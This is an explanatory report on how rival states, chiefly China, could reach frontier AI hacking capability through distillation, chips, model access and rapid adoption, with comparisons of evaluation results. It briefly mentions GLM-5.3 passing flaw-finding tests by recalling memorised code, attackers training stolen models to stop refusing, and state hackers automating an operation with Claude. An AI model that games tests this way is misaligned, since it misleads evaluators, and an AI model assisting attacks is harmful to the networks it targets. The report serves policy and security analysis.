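# How a rival state could reach frontier cyber capability: distillation, access to others' models and computing power, and rapid adoption

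## What it means to reach a frontier capability sooner than independent development allows

Frontier cyber capability is the ability of the most capable AI models to find flaws in software, turn those flaws into working attacks, and carry an attack through a computer network. A handful of companies, most of them American, build these models. A state whose laboratories trail these companies need not rely on its own research alone to catch up. It can train its models on a leading model's answers, or use or steal the leading model itself. It can also obtain computing hardware that other governments restrict, or put a slightly weaker model to use before its rivals put a stronger one to use. How much time each of these methods saves is disputed. Most of the public evidence concerns China and the United States, and much of it comes from American companies and agencies with a stake in the answer.

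### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given date. The ones that matter for hacking are large language models, which are neural networks that take in text and produce text, including program code and the commands that operate a computer. Their behaviour depends on their weights, which are billions of learned numbers.

Developers set those numbers in stages. In pre-training, they run a huge amount of text and code through the network and repeatedly adjust the weights to make it better at predicting what comes next. This takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. The resulting model contains a lot of knowledge but follows instructions badly, so the developers fine-tune it on a smaller collection of good examples, such as questions with their answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model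 attempts tasks, a program or another model scores each attempt, and the developers adjust the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. This method suits software well because a computer can automatically check whether a repaired program runs.

Anyone who has a model's weights can run the model and alter it. Some developers publish the weights, and anyone can download these open-weight models. Others keep the weights on their own servers and give customers access only through an API, an interface that accepts requests from a customer's programs and returns the model's answers. These closed models come with safeguards: training to refuse dangerous requests, filters on inputs and outputs, and staff who watch for misuse. Someone else who obtains the weights can run the model without the filters or the monitoring, and can train it to stop refusing.

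### Three levels of cyber capability

Finding a flaw, building an attack from it and carrying an attack through a network are different skills, and models did not acquire them all at once. The clearest measurements are of Claude Mythos Preview, a model the American company Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026.

A flaw, or vulnerability, is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider make the program misbehave. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Anthropic used the model to look for vulnerabilities. The team put a program and its source code in a container with no internet connection, asked the model in one paragraph to find a vulnerability, and left it to read the code, guess where a mistake might be and run the program to check. In OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, the model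 found a 27-year-old mistake that lets an attacker crash machines remotely. A thousand such runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000.

Many flaws do not lead to a working attack. Mythos Preview also found a sixteen-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, which the team thought would be hard to turn into an attack. An attacker needs an exploit, which is an input or program that uses the flaw to achieve something, typically to run the attacker's own code on the victim's machine. Anthropic's earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, was good at finding flaws but nearly useless at writing exploits. It produced working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, using flaws it had found in the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript. Mythos Preview produced 181 when the team repeated the experiment.

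Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, found a similar gap on ExploitBench, a test that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the security firm Bugcrowd built from 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Every model could trigger the flaws. Mythos Preview also ran code of its choice on 21 of them, which no other model did for any flaw in the standard test setup. Anthropic ran its own models for this comparison, but the makers of the test verified the results.

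A real operation takes much longer than a single exploit. The intruder has to explore the network, move from one machine to the next, and keep track of what has failed. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested this in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, using a cyber range, a simulated company network where full takeover takes 32 steps and, by the institute's estimate, 20 hours of human work. Mythos Preview completed the takeover in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version completed it in 6 of 10 attempts a month later. The range had no defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so the institute claimed only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once somebody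 had given it access.

Anthropic did not train the model specifically for these skills, which Carlini and colleagues attribute to general gains in coding, reasoning and autonomy. If they are right, a follower needs a very good general-purpose coding model to reach the same point, but not a special hacking programme, because much of the hacking skill will come with the model.

### The Mythos announcement and the reactions

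Anthropic kept the model off general sale. It offered access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations, so they could find and fix flaws in their own software first (Anthropic, *Project Glasswing*, 2026). The company also disclosed that it was discussing the model's offensive and defensive uses with US officials.

In June the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a joint warning about frontier AI and cyberattacks: "The timeline is not years, it is months." Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, which covered the warning, also reported that the US Commerce Department had placed export controls on two later Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and that the company had responded by shutting off access for everyone. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*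 (Martin, 2026) noted record numbers of vulnerability reports between the June warning and September, but no matching rise in attacks.

Chinese commentators mostly believed Anthropic's claims about the model but were bothered by being denied access to it. In reactions that ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* translated, analysts at the consulting firm IDC in China pointed out that Glasswing members could scan and repair software on which Chinese banks, hospitals and power companies also depend, while Chinese security firms would have to find the same flaws unaided. A writer at Founder Park, a Chinese outlet for entrepreneurs, compared the arrangement to a protection racket. The writer added that once leading developers stop selling their best models to the public, trailing laboratories can no longer train on those models' answers.

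Zhou Hongyi, founder of the security company 360, took the strongest position. In a June speech, he called Mythos a "cyber nuclear weapon" and argued that China needed its own as a deterrent (Shen, 2026, *Mutually assured disruption?*). He also had a commercial interest, since at the same event he unveiled two 360 products that the company presents as a home-grown rival to Mythos (Quartz, 2026).

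### The independent baseline and the time sum

A state reaches a capability early if it gets there before its independent baseline, the date by which it would have got there through its own research and lawful purchases alone. The capability here is a fixed level of skill, such as what Mythos Preview could do in April 2026, rather than parity with whichever model leads at the time, which would be a moving target. By October, Anthropic was already offering vetted security professionals a successor, Mythos 5.1.

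Nobody can observe the independent baseline, because it is counterfactual. People can measure the lag between a leading model's release and the release of a follower that does equally well on the same test. Recent estimates put China's lag at six or seven months. But Chinese developers achieved that lag with whatever help they had from American models and chips, so it doesn't show how far behind they would have been without that help. A short lag is equally consistent with shortcuts that saved a year and with talented laboratories that would have been close anyway. Much of the argument over policy is about which of these explanations is true.

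A release is also not the end of the wait. An operational capability is one that a state's own services can use against real targets, and the time to reach it has three parts:

**time to operational capability = waiting time + access time + adoption time**

The routes save time at different stages. Waiting time lasts until someone builds a suitable model. Access time is how long the state then takes to obtain the model, and adoption time is how long its services take to connect the model to their tools and start using it in their work.

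| Route | Where it saves time |
|---|---|
| Distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs) | Waiting time: domestic developers finish a comparable model earlier |
| Restricted chips, smuggled in or rented abroad | Waiting time, since training goes faster; adoption time too, since running a model at scale also takes chips |
| Using a foreign model through its API, through a reseller, or by downloading open weights | Waiting time ends when the foreign developer finishes; access time depends on how well that developer screens its users |
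| Stealing weights | Waiting time ends when the foreign developer finishes; access time is however long the theft takes |
| Stealing research | Waiting time |
| Preparing the state's services in advance | Adoption time |

Suppose, using invented figures, that after a leading model comes out, a rival's developers would need 18 months to match it unaided, and its services would then need 1 month to obtain the result and 6 months to put it to use. The total is 25 months. Distillation that cuts the 18 months to 10 reduces the total to 17. A theft that takes 3 months replaces both the 18 months of development and the 1 month to obtain the result, so the total is 9. If the services prepare beforehand and halve their 6 months, they save 3 months in every case, which is about an eighth of 25 months but a third of 9. The faster a state can obtain a model, the more the total time depends on how quickly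 its own bureaucracy can put the model to use.

The sum simplifies reality in two ways. The parts can overlap, since a service can build its tools around an older model while it waits for a better one. What counts as "suitable" also depends on the target. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, an analysis from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), points out that weaker models inside purpose-built systems have outperformed stronger ones. Chinese state-sponsored hackers did not need to wait for a Chinese model to carry out one operation in 2025. The paper notes that they used Claude to automate 80 to 90 percent of it, before Mythos Preview existed.

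### Anthropic's statement of the routes

In *2028* (May 2026), an influential version of the case that China is catching up by such means, Anthropic argues that Chinese models are close to American ones because of talent and two workarounds. The first is computing power, which Chinese developers get by smuggling American chips or by using them in data centres elsewhere in Asia. American export law covers the sale of chips but not their remote use. The second is access to American models, which the developers distil and also use to speed up their own research. Anthropic adds that a state with slightly weaker models could still come out ahead by adopting them faster, and that a regime can field a new capability in "weeks, not years". It does not list theft of weights as a workaround.

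Anthropic asks for tighter chip controls with more money for enforcement, a law that makes what it calls distillation attacks clearly illegal, and government help in exporting American AI. Each would hinder Anthropic's competitors or help its sales, which is a reason to check its claims. Some are better supported than others. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times based on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other records, confirms that Chinese companies and universities widely train on American models' output. It also says that distillation cannot reproduce a leading model's full abilities or remove the need for advanced chips. Anthropic gives no timed example to support its phrase "weeks, not years".

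The essay's biggest claim is about how fast China would progress independently. Anthropic forecasts that closing the workarounds could open an American lead of 12 to 24 months, which presumes that the workarounds explain today's small gap more than talent does. China's commerce ministry rejects this premise. In *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, published in the state-run Global Times, Chen and Li (2026) report that the ministry's spokesperson called the accusations groundless and distillation a common practice that American companies also use. Doubts also come from the West, where Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that Americans who fear a Chinese lead often mistake ambitions for achievements, and that Chinese models have trailed in tests throughout the past year.

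### Companies, states and the question of who the rival is

Anthropic describes Chinese laboratories as controlled by the Communist Party, and so treats a model at a Chinese company as nearly equivalent to one held by the Chinese state. The evidence for that is mixed. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) accuses six Chinese companies of distilling American models "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a much weaker claim than that the government directed them. IAPS, however, describes an established pipeline that carries newly discovered software flaws to the Chinese state, which may report them to the software's makers or keep them for attacks. If a model's weights are open, the company's wishes hardly matter, because a military unit can download them like anyone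 else.

That last channel may be narrowing. Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, reported in November that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot had reduced the offensive cyber capabilities of their latest models after the commerce ministry proposed to ban the export of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure. Alibaba also did not release the weights of its newest flagship model. The ban would stop sales abroad but leave domestic services free to use the same technology. If Chinese companies keep their strongest hacking models at home, outsiders will learn less from their public releases about what the Chinese state can obtain.

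Anthropic named Russia, Iran and North Korea alongside China as sponsors of cyberattacks, but none of the three has a laboratory near the frontier, and they may be many years from building a model like Mythos Preview independently. They only have to wait until somebody else finishes a model that they can reach. Chinese decisions about publishing model weights therefore matter to them at least as much as American safeguards do. Ding and Anderson cite researchers at the security firm CrowdStrike who found hackers using a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries, and Martin mentions Russia-linked misuse of Claude.

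Even in friendly countries, companies look for ways around American control. The Tokyo company Sakana AI sells a system that switches between other developers' public models, and advertises it as a way to get frontier performance that export controls cannot cut off.

From Beijing's point of view, the United States is the rival that reached frontier cyber capability first. In *AI's Mythos Moment Arrives*, Li (2026), a director at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a Beijing think tank, described Glasswing as an exclusive club that entrenches American technological dominance and concluded that China must become self-reliant. In September, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, named Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a growing danger to the country's critical infrastructure. As Martin reported, Chen did not allege that anyone had used either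 model against China, and he did not mention China's own offensive operations, which Beijing routinely denies.

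## How far behind rival models are in hacking skill

Nobody can convert a ten-point difference in test scores directly into months, so testers compare release dates instead. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, writes the lag as a formula:

**gap = D − T**

D is the follower's release date, and T is the earliest date on which any closed model reached the follower's score.

GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai (also called Zhipu), came out in June 2026. When the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested it on short hacking tasks, it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier, in February. On cyber ranges, it only got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which came out in November 2025, just under seven months before GLM-5.2.

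A lag measures how long ago the leaders reached the follower's current level, but not how far they have advanced since. In yaroslavvb's June data, which cover general ability, GLM-5.2 scored 51 and was 3.4 months behind GPT-5.4, the closed model it matched. The best closed model already scored 60. GLM-5.2's lag would not change if an American company released a model twice as good tomorrow.

### AISI's comparison of open and closed models

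The GLM-5.2 example comes from AISI's July 2026 study, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which compared open-weight models with closed ones. Because both open models were Chinese and the leading closed ones were American, the result also gives an estimate of China's lag, at least for models that Chinese companies publish.

AISI gave each model 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography, attacks on websites and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). Eighteen suited someone with a technical background but little security experience, 25 an apprentice with one to three years in the field, 19 a practitioner with three to ten years, and 8 an expert with more than ten. Each model had five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per attempt. GLM-5.2 matched Opus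 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex at all four levels. V4-Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

AISI tested long attacks on The Last Ones, a range that simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network and that it had used to test Mythos Preview in April. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that was below the frontier in hacking. AISI put less weight on these results because it has only a few ranges. It is also unclear from a stalled run whether the model lacked the skill for the next step or failed to keep track of a long task. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 nearly finished the attack, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

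AISI concluded that the lag was 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The older figures come from internal tests, so outsiders can't easily check how much the gap has narrowed. A late 2025 test by the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is consistent with them. Kimi K2 Thinking, a November 2025 model from the Chinese company Moonshot, solved 40 percent of the tasks in Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles. Claude Opus 4, by then more than five months old, solved 46.9 percent, and GPT-5 solved 73.5 percent. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) used different tests from AISI's short tasks and also matched GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.6.

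The open models were also cheaper. A full range run cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On short tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4-Pro cost $0.28. AISI calculated these costs from the developers' advertised prices but ran the open models elsewhere, and a state with its own hardware would have different costs. At the advertised prices, an attacker could make about 70 V4-Pro runs for the price of one Opus run, but the extra runs wouldn't help much if the model stalls at the same step every time.

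### Kimi K3 and the gap in exploits

AISI warned that its result didn't show whether open models would reproduce the jump that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made in April. The first evidence came within weeks, from a joint British and American test of Moonshot's Kimi K3. Moonshot released the model on 16 July, and *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* reported the test a week later.

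One part was ExploitBench, the test with 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. A model receives a flawed version of the engine and the patch that repairs it, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. To give partial credit, CAISI checks for 16 achievements, from reaching the faulty code and crashing the engine, through reading and writing memory at will, to running any code the attacker likes.

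Kimi K3 earned 32.2 percent of the available credit, compared with 24.4 percent for GLM-5.2 and an average of 76.2 percent for the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. All of Kimi K3's credit came from the lower levels of the scoring scale. It did not use any of the 41 flaws to run code of its choice, while the leading American models did so with an average of 20. The Decoder suggests that Moonshot, Kimi K3's developer, trained it on answers from American models whose safeguards block this kind of work.

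Kimi K3 did better on The Last Ones, where it averaged 17 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It also completed the attack in one of its ten attempts, while the most reliable closed models did so six or seven times. The later steps take more work, as TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* explains. Early steps involve reconnaissance and breaking into a website, while later ones involve reverse engineering and tampering with the company's software supply chain, which require more specialist knowledge and longer sequences of actions. An average of 17 steps is therefore less than halfway through the work. One success in ten attempts is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1 percent to about 45 percent.

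The institutes did not convert these results into a lag in months, but AISI's April averages for the same range allow a rough estimate. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and Mythos Preview averaged 22. If Kimi K3 is matched to the model with the nearest score, Opus 4.6, the lag is about five months. If the matched model must score at least as high as Kimi K3, Opus 4.6 falls one step short, so the match is Mythos Preview and the lag is just over three months. Because a single step can change the estimate by about two months, small differences between published lags don't mean much.

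CAISI tries to get around this dependence on single tests by combining many tests into one scale. It assigns each model an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ, and assumes that the probability of success, p, depends only on the difference between them:

**p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))**

A statistical program then finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit the results. On CAISI's charts, an extra 400 points of ability multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so a model with a 50 percent chance would rise to about 91 percent. CAISI selects the models that beat every earlier model from their own country, beginning with OpenAI's o1, and draws a straight trend line for each country. Both lines rise, and the Chinese line stays below the American one. Kimi K3's position is less certain than the others because CAISI had only its ExploitBench results.

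### GLM-5.3 and the disagreement over its lag

Z.ai announced a stronger model, GLM-5.3, in August. It had trained the model specifically to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai's own results, reported in eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, show that GLM-5.3 finds flaws about as well as Mythos 5 but is much worse at exploiting them. On CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent and Mythos 5 scored 83.8 percent. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 percent and Mythos 5 scored 78.0 percent.

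Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the proliferation they had expected since April had arrived. In Anthropic's comparison on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, according to Kumari (2026) in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. In another Anthropic test, GLM-5.3 hijacked the target program in 4 of 100 tasks, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 failed all of them.

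China's lag on the ExploitBench comparison is a little over four months, the time between Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview and Z.ai's announcement of GLM-5.3. A dangerous GLM-5.3 helps Anthropic's case for tighter limits on Chinese AI, and Z.ai has its own reasons to want the model to look strong. But the latest official evaluation of GLM-5.3, which CAISI published on 17 September, supports a similar figure. US officials estimated a lag of around four months, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

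Researchers outside government have estimated longer lags. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses an index of cyber tests compiled by the research group Epoch AI, and finds that GLM-5.3 scores as well as closed models did six to seven months earlier. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, measured the length of tasks that models can complete half the time, based on how long the tasks would take a human expert. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus put open models about 5.7 months behind. Lyptus also found that this task length has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. If both figures are right, the best open models can handle tasks about half as long as the best closed models.

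| Tester | Follower and type of test | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2, short tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2, cyber ranges | just under 7 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro, short tasks | 5 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, combined scale | 4 months |
| US officials, in The Straits Times | GLM-5.3 | about 4 months |
| Epoch AI (Barry) | GLM-5.3, index of cyber tests | 6 to 7 months |
| Lyptus, in The Decoder | Open models, length of tasks | 5.7 months |

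CAISI and Epoch AI also disagree about whether Chinese models are further behind in hacking than in general ability. CAISI matched GLM-5.2's general ability to that of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, which puts it six months behind overall but only four months behind in hacking. Epoch AI found that open models have lagged by an average of four months in general ability since January, but by six to seven months in hacking. The choice of tests probably explains much of this disagreement, so neither result is good evidence that Chinese models are especially strong or weak at hacking.

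The company Irregular tests models on longer attacks based on real incidents. In its CyScenarioBench, a model has to choose its own route into a network, carry out steps that depend on each other, and recover when an approach fails. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that every publicly evaluated model scored zero at the end of 2025, and that closed models started solving scenarios in early 2026. GLM-5.2 solved none, and Kimi K3 became the first open-weight model to solve one, about half a year after closed models first did. But Kimi K3 completed no tasks in Irregular's FrontierCyber, which tests whether models can find new flaws in real products.

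GLM-5.3 later completed 3 of 13 scenarios at least once each. Realtid's *Kinesisk AI hackade nätverk i test* reports that in separate and not quite identical tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 scenarios and Google's Gemini 4 Argon completed 12 of 12. Open models took half a year to reach the first success, but during that time the leading models went from occasional successes to completing nearly every scenario.

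### Tests in which Chinese models drew level

Some tests show a much smaller gap, or none. In November, the testing company Vals tested models' ability to hack mock corporate networks. In one scenario the model entered through a public website, and in the other it broke into one company to reach another. Daybreak, a restricted OpenAI model for cyber work, did best, completing 81 percent of the tasks on average. An open DeepSeek model completed 73 percent, according to the-geek.ru's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*. An attack cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with GPT-6-Sol. Vals researcher Nikhil Ravi said that open models were beginning to catch up with the best models available only through trusted-access programmes.

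The Israeli security firm A Security got a result even more favourable to the Chinese models later that month. It generated web applications with 14 planted flaws each and tested seven models on them, as described in Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93 percent of the flaws in every run. GLM-5.3 found 86 percent per run, the same as the best American model, Gemini 3.8 Flash. GLM-5.3 was also the only model to find every flaw at least once over three runs. DeepSeek cost $0.81 per confirmed flaw, compared with $9.54 to $31.85 for the American models, though these figures leave out several parts of a full scan.

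These results conflict with the institutes' less than they seem to. The models A Security tested worked inside the company's own four-agent system, which gave them all the same 100 leads to follow. The system did part of the planning, and Irregular found open models weakest at long-term planning. Finding a planted flaw in a web application is also much easier than writing an exploit for Chrome, and Chinese models had already been strong at finding flaws for months. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported in June that two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, had found that GLM-5.2 matched leading American models at investigating incidents and discovering vulnerabilities. A Security's comparison also included no Anthropic model.

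Vals' result is harder to explain this way, because its tasks covered whole networks. The DeepSeek model it tested may be newer than the models in the July tests, but age can't be the whole explanation, since GLM-5.3 was still far behind the leaders in Irregular's October results. Vals gave its models multi-stage instructions, which may have removed some of the planning that Irregular's scenarios require. The gap between 73 and 81 percent also can't be converted into a time lag without knowing when an American model first reached 73 percent.

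### Problems with lag as a measure

Testers can underestimate a model by giving it too little time or help. When Lyptus raised GPT-5.3-Codex's budget from two million to ten million tokens, the length of the tasks it could handle rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models' best performance because it did not tune its setup for them. The budget seems to have affected the lag less than the raw scores, because each open model still matched the same closed ones when AISI allowed 50 million tokens per task on a larger set of tasks. CAISI limited models to 300 messages per ExploitBench task. A state's own hackers could spend far more on a target they cared about and build better tools around the model.

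More attempts help if failure is partly luck. If a model has a 10 percent chance of success on each independent try, it has a 90 percent chance of at least one success in 22 tries. In a simulated network, the failed tries cost only money. A real company might notice the first one, block the intruder and repair the flaw. The Last Ones has no defenders to do this, so it overstates the ability of a model that needs many attempts. A Security's test had no human defenders either, though it did include firewalls and limits on how quickly a model could send requests, which the Chinese models handled well.

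Some scores may reflect memory more than skill. Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Code the model reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80 percent of the successful runs Irregular examined, according to *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026). A model that remembers the original code can spot the difference without understanding the flaw. Irregular has seen closed models do this too, so it doesn't necessarily bias the comparison against one side. But CAISI found that GLM-5.2 performed much worse than Opus 4.6 on a private programming test it could not have seen in training, even though the two were level in CAISI's cyber tests. That is a reason to be more cautious about Chinese results on public tests than on A Security's freshly generated ones.

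The comparison also depends on the version of the American model. CAISI and the joint Kimi K3 test used leading American models with their outer safeguards, such as filters, switched off. This makes sense for measuring ability and approximates what a trusted American user might get, but an ordinary customer gets a model that may block an attack halfway through. GLM-5.2 never refused in the ten ExploitBench tasks on which CAISI checked its safeguards. For a hacker choosing between the two public versions, the American lead could be much smaller than the measured lag suggests, or disappear.

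A model that is months behind can also do serious damage, because the leaders' better models do not protect users who have not yet received a security fix. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to Firefox users. For about $1,000 in computing costs, the model worked out the flaws behind the fixes and built attacks that could read any file on the computer of someone who visited a malicious page. It did this for six recent Firefox releases.

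All these tests are limited to models the testers could access. Z.ai gave GLM-5.3 to selected security partners while it held back the weights for two weeks, and a state could use a stronger model privately for much longer. Some Chinese companies have also reduced the cyber functions of the models they release. American companies, too, use models privately before outsiders can test them. The lag between each side's best models, including private ones, could therefore be longer or shorter than the published four to seven months.

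## How distillation works and what limits it

Distillation, in which a "student" model trains on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model, may explain part of that short lag. How much the student gains depends on how much of the teacher's output the student's developer can see and how good the student already was.

### Matching the teacher's probabilities

Distillation began as a way for developers to shrink their own models. A network that recognises pictures gives a probability to every possible label, including the wrong ones. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, argued that the probabilities of the wrong labels contain much of what the network has learned. The network might give a photo of a BMW a tiny probability of being a garbage truck and a far smaller one of being a carrot. A smaller "student" model trained to match both probabilities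 learns that cars look more like trucks than like vegetables, which it would not learn from the label "BMW" alone.

Training works by reducing a number called the loss. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, give the loss for distillation in a form equivalent to this:

**L = (1 − α) × [−log p(correct answer)] + α × [−Σ q(k) log p(k)]**

Here q(k) is the teacher's probability for option k, p(k) is the student's, and the sum runs over all options. The first bracket is the ordinary training loss on the correct answer. The second is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's, and α sets the balance between the two brackets. In a language model, the options are all the tokens that could come next, and the developer adds up the loss over every position in the text.

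Suppose the teacher gives three possible next words probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the student gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The second bracket is then 0.89. Training adjusts the student's weights to lower this value towards its minimum of 0.80, which it would reach if the student matched the teacher exactly.

A confident teacher puts nearly all the probability on one option, and the others become too small to affect the loss. Hinton and his co-authors therefore divided the network's raw scores, z, by a "temperature", T, before turning them into probabilities:

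**q(k) = e^(z_k / T) / Σ e^(z_j / T)**

A higher temperature (T) spreads the probability more evenly. The student trains at the same high temperature and goes back to T = 1 afterwards. On a test of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one made 146. When the smaller one also learned to match the large one's probabilities at T = 20, it made 74. In another run, the researchers removed every 3 from the student's training examples. After they corrected one number in the student, it recognised 98.6 percent of the 3s in the test, because it had learned what a 3 looks like from the teacher's probabilities for other digits.

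### Distillation through an API

Customers of a closed model rarely see these probabilities. Many providers used to return some of them but restricted this because outsiders could use them to extract information about the model, according to *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026). Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3 at the Allen Institute for AI, therefore says in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that distillation in the original sense is impossible through an API. People now use the term to mean training on text that another model wrote.

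Kim and Rush had already shown that text alone can be enough. They had a large translation model write its best translation of each sentence, then trained a small model on those translations as if they were correct. The loss is then the same as in ordinary language-model training:

**L = −(1/N) × Σ log p(next token | all tokens so far)**

Training the student only on the teacher's final output discards most of the information the teacher could provide. In German-to-English translation, that output accounted for only 1.3 percent of the teacher's total probability on average, with the rest spread over other wordings. Even so, Kim and Rush's best student ran ten times faster than its teacher and translated almost as well.

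The simplest records to copy are questions with their answers. Reasoning traces, the intermediate steps a model writes before its answer, are more useful because they show the student model how to break a problem down. DeepSeek demonstrated this with its own reasoning model, R1. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes how DeepSeek had R1 write long solutions to a large set of problems, kept the correct ones, and fine-tuned smaller open models on them. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that most of these student models were trained on about 800,000 samples. They did better than small models DeepSeek had tried to train directly by reinforcement learning.

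A developer can also copy records of tool use. When a model works on a programming task, it opens files, runs commands, reads the error messages and tries again. The customer's software usually carries out these actions, so the customer can log them all even if the provider hides the model's reasoning. Lambert thought Claude was a much more valuable teacher for this kind of work in early 2026 than its predecessors had been.

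The teacher can also grade the student's attempts during reinforcement learning, in which case the student never trains on the teacher's own text. A simple program can check a sum, but checking whether a student has correctly converted a large program into another programming language takes a very capable judge, as CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) points out. CNAS, a Washington think tank that wants tougher action against Chinese distillation, also describes developers using a teacher to clean their training data. In his note *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert doubts that grading by the strongest models matters much, arguing that such grades are messy and that these models cost too much to use this way.

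### What distillation saves and what the student's developer still pays for

| What the developer takes | What it saves | What it still has to pay for |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | Experts to write examples | Good questions, and checking the answers |
| Reasoning traces | Some failed experiments in teaching a model to reason | Reinforcement learning to make the reasoning reliable |
| Records of tool use | Demonstrations by skilled programmers | Practice environments in which the student can work |
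| Grades | Human graders, or a grading model of its own | Computing power for all the attempts the teacher grades |

Lambert says that collecting good questions is often the hardest part of building a fine-tuning set today, especially when each question needs a working environment for later reinforcement learning.

Using a model to compare answers can save a lot of human labour. For one part of R1's training, DeepSeek needed to know which of two answers people would find more helpful. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company built a set of 66,000 comparisons by having another of its models, DeepSeek-V3, judge each pair four times. A developer without a good enough model for this could pay to use somebody else's.

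But the student first has to be a strong base model. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) says that model's final training run took 2.788 million chip-hours, which would cost $5.6 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Pre-training accounted for 96 percent of the chip-hours. The fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that followed, in which DeepSeek also distilled reasoning from R1, accounted for about 0.2 percent. These figures leave out earlier research and failed experiments. A follower can avoid pre-training by starting from another developer's open-weight model, but the result then depends on that model's quality.

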